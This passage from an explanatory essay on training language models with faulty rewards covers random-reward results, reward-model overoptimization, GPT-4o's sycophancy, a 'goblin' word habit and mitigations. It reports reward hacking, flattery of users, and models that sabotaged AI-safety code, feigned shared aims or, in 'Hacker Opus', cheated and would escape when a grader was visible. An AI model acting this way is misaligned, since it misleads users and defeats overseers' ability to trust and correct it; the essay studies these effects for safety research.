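Part of the difference between the checkpoints may come from their starting accuracy. Raising the log-odds of success by 1 takes a model that starts at 2.5% to 6.5%, and one that starts at 13.5% to 30%. Mao and colleagues also compared two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5%, though with correct rewards. The two checkpoints reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

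A model's *reachability* is the performance that further training can attain from it, and random rewards have been proposed as a way to measure it. On this view, the model already has the ability but seldom uses it, and random updates sometimes make it easier to use. In one experiment, random tokens replaced the questions in the training prompts. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have learned to solve problems from prompts that contained none, so the instruction must have drawn out behaviour that was useful on real problems.

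A coin-flip reward gives the model no information about which answers are correct, as Mao and colleagues stress, but picking the best of 32 runs requires test scores, which depend on the correct answers. Their definition of reachability uses the average over runs, which is a much safer measure.

### Which explanations are compatible

A full explanation has to cover both what moves the policy and why that movement raises its score. Clipping or chance may move the policy, and the score may rise because the model writes Python code more often, recalls memorized answers or formats its output more clearly. Clipping could amplify recall of a test problem as easily as it amplifies code, so the explanations by Shao and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues can both be right about the same run.

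None of these explanations is complete. Clipping acts on Llama models too, without the same benefit. Contamination can't produce gains on newly generated problems. Reachability describes how much a model can improve, but not what causes the improvement. Gupta and Joshi also consider the question open, and note that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

The clearest disagreement is over whether random rewards improve performance without clipping. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain, but Chen and colleagues often found one. Settling this would take many runs with and without clipping, the same number of updates in each, a prompt that gets the starting model's best performance, and problems that the model can't have seen.

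### Controls for claims about a reward

To credit a reward with a gain, a researcher now needs to show that random rewards don't produce it. The random-reward run should use the same prompts, optimizer and number of updates, and should be repeated with several seeds because single runs vary so much. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward baselines and tests on several model families.

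In the original experiment, correct rewards raised scores by 7.7 points more than random (coin-flip) rewards did. Correctness may have contributed more than this difference, because the two rewards can produce similar scores in different ways. Under correct rewards, the share of responses with code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in plain language, whereas under random rewards it stayed high.

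Shao and colleagues tested two published methods across model families. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single problem. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on Llama or OLMo2. Yan and colleagues found signs of the same contamination in Qwen3-8B, so switching to a newer Qwen model isn't enough to avoid it. Yin and colleagues also used Qwen3 models when they found that different rewards produced similar MATH-500 gains, so a random-reward baseline would help there too.

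Reward signals should be compared on benchmarks newer than the model. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release, correct rewards kept a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Because each exam has only 30 questions, a larger set of new problems would give a more reliable comparison.

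## What faulty reward signals teach

A coin-flip reward favours no response on average, but the errors in a real reward signal favour some kinds of response over others. For example, raters may prefer flattering responses, or a test suite may pass one kind of wrong program. The optimizer reinforces whatever the overrated responses have in common, and over thousands of updates the model can learn to produce it routinely.

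### Overoptimization

Training against an imperfect score often improves the model at first and then makes it worse, even though the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough quality judgments from people would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, which they called the *gold* model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the result with the gold model.

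They optimized in two ways, with best-of-n sampling and with PPO without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$ for the distance from the initial policy, the formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

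Here $R$ is the gain in gold score. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early improvement, and $\beta$ describes the later damage (this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty coefficient). Setting the derivatives to zero puts the best-of-n peak at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement learning peak at $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

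The coefficients in this table are invented ($\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-n, 0.5 and 0.15 for reinforcement learning), but the shapes match the findings.

| KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 1.55 |
| 400 | 20 | out of reach | 1.01 |

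Best-of-n can't move far from the original policy because its KL divergence is only $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 5.9, and reaching 100 would take more samples than anyone could draw. PPO builds each update on the previous ones, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much optimization two different methods have done. Some changes to a policy also increase divergence without affecting the proxy score or the gold score. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the gold-score curves looked much more alike, although PPO's peaked somewhat higher.

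Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The other formula can't be right near the origin, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the policy and made the decline milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold labels. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times didn't. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same.

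Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then 1 point above average in true quality, on average, so higher-scoring responses are still better on average. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors have to get worse as training changes the policy's responses. This can happen if the policy starts writing responses unlike any that the annotators compared.

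### What later work changed

DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning described DPO and similar methods well. Their best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in $d$, had a similar error, so the fit doesn't favor the reinforcement learning formula. Correcting for response length didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length.

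Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$, they prove that the average gain in quality can't exceed

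$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. A policy can't do better than choose the best of those, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. A small divergence budget also limits how selective the policy can be, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

More comparisons therefore raise the ceiling only slowly. If $p$ is 1%, the ceiling is about $2.9\sigma$ with 3,000 comparisons and $4.2\sigma$ with 300,000, so a hundred times more labelling raises it by less than half. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget of about $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks optimizing for the proxy's errors.

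To test the law, they sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, formed up to 300,000 pairs, and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. But they optimized by best-of-n sampling or by reweighting the policy's responses, so their results don't show whether the law holds for a policy trained with PPO or GRPO. The bound also levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, so a developer can use it to estimate how much improvement the data can support, but not how much performance falls with further optimization.

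### User approval and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the likely cause of the sycophancy. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and for this update it had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This data is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

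This can happen even when no single signal in a weighted sum is absurd. Suppose the primary signal scores a balanced reply at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.7, while predicted user approval is 0.3 for the balanced reply and 0.8 for the flattering one. If approval has a quarter of the total weight, the balanced reply wins by 0.1. If approval has half the weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.1. A developer who separately tested two changes, each shifting a quarter of the weight to approval, would see no problem with either. OpenAI similarly reports that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

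The release tests missed the problem partly because they measured the same thing as the new reward. In a small trial with real users, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the users seemed to like the model. Its automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

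The thumbs data is the most plausible cause of the sycophancy, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it was the only one. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI says that memory sometimes worsens sycophancy. Training the same model without the thumbs signal would show how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

### The goblins

A much smaller fault is easier to trace because it made the model use unusual words more often. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a single personality setting, an optional "Nerdy" style in which OpenAI had trained the model to be playful.

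The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, almost 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the responses with those words. That figure doesn't show how large the advantage was in each dataset. Responses with goblins were probably also more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured playfulness and increased mentions of goblins as a side effect.

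OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. A plausible explanation is that all prompts share the same weights. If a change to the weights triples the odds of "goblin" wherever a metaphor would fit, the word also becomes three times as common in ordinary conversation, although it remains much rarer there.

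A habit that had begun as a small bias in one reward then became part of the demonstrations for the next model. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, among the model-written responses it used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never shipped with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

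The optimizer can amplify such small biases. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a bonus of 0.01 for a goblin can count as much as a correct answer when the responses otherwise score the same. OpenAI hasn't said whether it normalizes rewards this way.

### Hacking in training environments

A model can learn to satisfy an automatic checker without doing the task, even though such a checker doesn't reward flattery or whimsy. Moya and colleagues cite a case in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether a response gave the right labels, and models often listed the label of every example instead of giving a rule. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies hacks that a model learned in earlier fine-tuning.

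A larger worry is that a model that learns to cheat its checker will also behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in extra training documents or in the prompt, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments they knew were vulnerable.

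The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then made the model behave well in chat, but it still behaved badly in tasks where it acted as an agent.

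In one variant of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider bad behaviour disappeared. The checker, the optimizer and the cheating were essentially unchanged, so what a model learns from exploiting a faulty reward also depends on how the prompt presents the cheating.

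The researchers designed the experiment to make hacking likely by supplying the knowledge and selecting the environments, so the 12% isn't an estimate for an ordinary training run.

A later Anthropic study found a narrower effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes this August 2026 study by Qi and colleagues, which was part of Anthropic's response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents the month before. The attack drew attention to faulty or impossible training tasks, where cheating may be the only way to score. The researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find and nicknamed it "Hacker Opus".

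Hacker Opus cheated readily on benchmarks. On tasks without hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the regular model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the open internet when someone urged it to. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and putting a clearly visible grader in its environment.

Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which training a model to write insecure code made it immoral in general. It even named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The results of the two Anthropic studies also seem to conflict, but the studies used different starting models and environments. A model that already has a settled character may treat cheating as specific to graded tasks, whereas a less developed one may treat it as evidence of what kind of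 model it is. This is a guess, and testing it would require training several starting models in the same environments.

The narrow result is only partly reassuring. Many jobs that companies give AI agents include test suites, scoring scripts or acceptance checks, so they can look a lot like graded tasks. An ordinary conversational safety test could also miss the problem completely, because nothing in it suggests a grade.

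### Measuring which traits a reward favours

OpenAI found the goblin reward by looking for a habit that people had already noticed. A more general method would measure, during a training run, which behaviours are becoming more common and why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition* for this purpose. A trait is any property of the model's behaviour whose frequency can change in training. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and Apollo Research reports checking it on different training pipelines and models. The aim is to use measurement to settle questions that researchers now mostly argue about in words, and to find the pressure behind a misaligned trait so that developers can remove the cause.

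The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives a simple example of such a pressure. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 otherwise. As the penalty gets weaker and $1/\beta$ grows, the share of responses with the trait changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(s,r)$$

A trait becomes more common if responses that have it earn more reward on average, whatever the reason. Suppose 1% of responses mention a goblin, these responses earn 0.1 more reward on average than the others, and the two groups otherwise have the same spread of rewards. The odds that a response mentions a goblin then rise by a factor of $e^{0.1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.05$ this factor is 7.4, which raises the share of responses with goblins from 1% to about 7%.

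This calculation treats each prompt separately, so it can't predict how a habit spreads from Nerdy prompts to others. It also assumes the trait is a property of the text. Some traits are internal, such as how strongly the network represents a concept while reading a given response, and these can change even when the text doesn't.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) handles both kinds of change with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. For one update from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to $\pi_{\text{new}}$ it reads

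$$\Delta\bar s=\underbrace{\sum_y\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(y)-\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\big)\,s_{\text{old}}(y)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{\sum_y\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\,\big(s_{\text{new}}(y)-s_{\text{old}}(y)\big)}_{\text{transmission}}$$

Selection is the change in a trait that comes from writing different responses, and transmission is the change in the trait within the same responses. For a trait such as "mentions a goblin", transmission is always zero.

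In one experiment, a model trained with GRPO on the GSM8K arithmetic problems for 20 steps, with a small KL penalty. The traits were features that had been found in the model by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate components. The researchers kept the model's twelfth-layer representation of any given text fixed, which removed transmission. The equation then tracked the changes in the features accurately, as was nearly guaranteed because it is an accounting identity. A feature's correlation with reward at the start tended to indicate whether it would become more or less common, but didn't reliably predict by how much. The features also levelled off early, while the model's accuracy kept improving.

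Two motives that produce the same answers correlate equally with reward, so correlation alone can't explain why training would favour one over the other. In Redwood Research's behavioural selection model, an informal account of the same process, training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets reinforced, but the result also depends on how likely the pattern was beforehand.

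The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when these two factors would favour reasoning about the reward itself over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In this model, more varied training tasks favour reasoning about reward. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so if such reasoning starts out ten times less likely, multiplying the variety of tasks by a fixed factor makes up for it. This could help explain Hacker Opus, because flawed environments have different flaws but all have a grader, so attention to the grader is useful in every one. The toy model hasn't yet shown that this happens in a real language model.

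### Restraining the optimizer

Developers can limit how far the optimizer follows a faulty signal, usually with a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping early. At a given distance from the initial policy, runs with different penalties had the same gold score, even though the penalty raised the proxy score. A stronger penalty only made runs settle sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings. PPO's clipping, which holds the policy close to its recent versions, also slowed the drift and seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, for reasons they couldn't explain.

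With a correctness reward, the KL penalty should in theory keep accepted errors from displacing correct responses. Both earn the same reward, so the optimum keeps their original proportion. In Moya and colleagues' experiment with misleading hints, the optimum under a weak penalty would have been about half correct responses and half errors, but after training almost all the responses were errors. The reward didn't favour the errors, so the shift came from how training changed the shared weights. Copying a hint is probably easier to strengthen across many prompts than applying the real rule. The KL penalty offers less protection with a preference reward, because a flattering response can score higher than an honest one, and it then becomes more likely relative to the honest one at any penalty strength.

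Early stopping requires a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward's errors, which Gao and colleagues had in the gold model. They also found that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change smoothly with the size of the reward model, which might let a developer estimate the peak from runs that use less compute. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o would have given no reason to stop, since neither the automated tests nor the user trial showed a decline.

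*Gradient regularization* restrains training in another way. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the objective, giving

$$J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\big\|^2$$

with $\gamma$ for the strength of the penalty. This favours weights around which the reward changes little. The hope is that a policy that exploits a quirk of the scorer depends on exact details, so that small changes in the weights would lower its reward, while a policy that earns its reward honestly is more stable. But the hope can fail. A goblin in every metaphor, or a program that ends the same way for every task, could be a very stable way to score well.

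For correctness, Moya and colleagues' proof about the limits of the training record also applies to regularization, because regularization uses no information beyond that record. Regularization may still help when the errors happen to be of a kind it discourages.

### Repairing the signal

Developers can remove the cause by correcting the reward signal, if they know what is wrong with it. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. Without the filtering, supervised fine-tuning would have kept teaching the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt for coding tasks instead. OpenAI had also used a prompt to address GPT-4o's flattery at first, before restoring the earlier version of the model. Such an instruction can hide a trait quickly, but it does not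 change the weights.

After the GPT-4o case, OpenAI needed to change how it decides on releases as well as how it trains models. It now plans to test for sycophancy before launch and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. For correctness rewards, the comparable step is to have someone check a sample of the accepted responses, as Moya and colleagues did in their audits.

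Penalizing the bad behaviour directly creates another reward that a model can exploit. The penalty applies only to cheating that the detector catches, so undetected cheating keeps its full reward and becomes more common relative to both honest work and clumsy cheating. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, argues that models trained for high scores increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks that none of the available fixes is dependable yet.

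Developers can also reward behaviour they want and rely on it to spread, as the goblins did. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports on an experiment in which OpenAI mixed a small share of such training into its usual reinforcement learning. The training used realistic conversations about health, law, science and other fields, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness about reasoning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which included tests of deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on reward hacking. Later harmful fine-tuning eroded the trained traits less than it did in the baseline model.

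The number of improved benchmarks doesn't show how large the improvements were, and a model that does better on tests of reward hacking may still cheat in a flawed training environment, where cheating is rewarded. Running the beneficial training alongside environments like those that produced Hacker Opus would show whether the good behaviour or the cheating spreads further.
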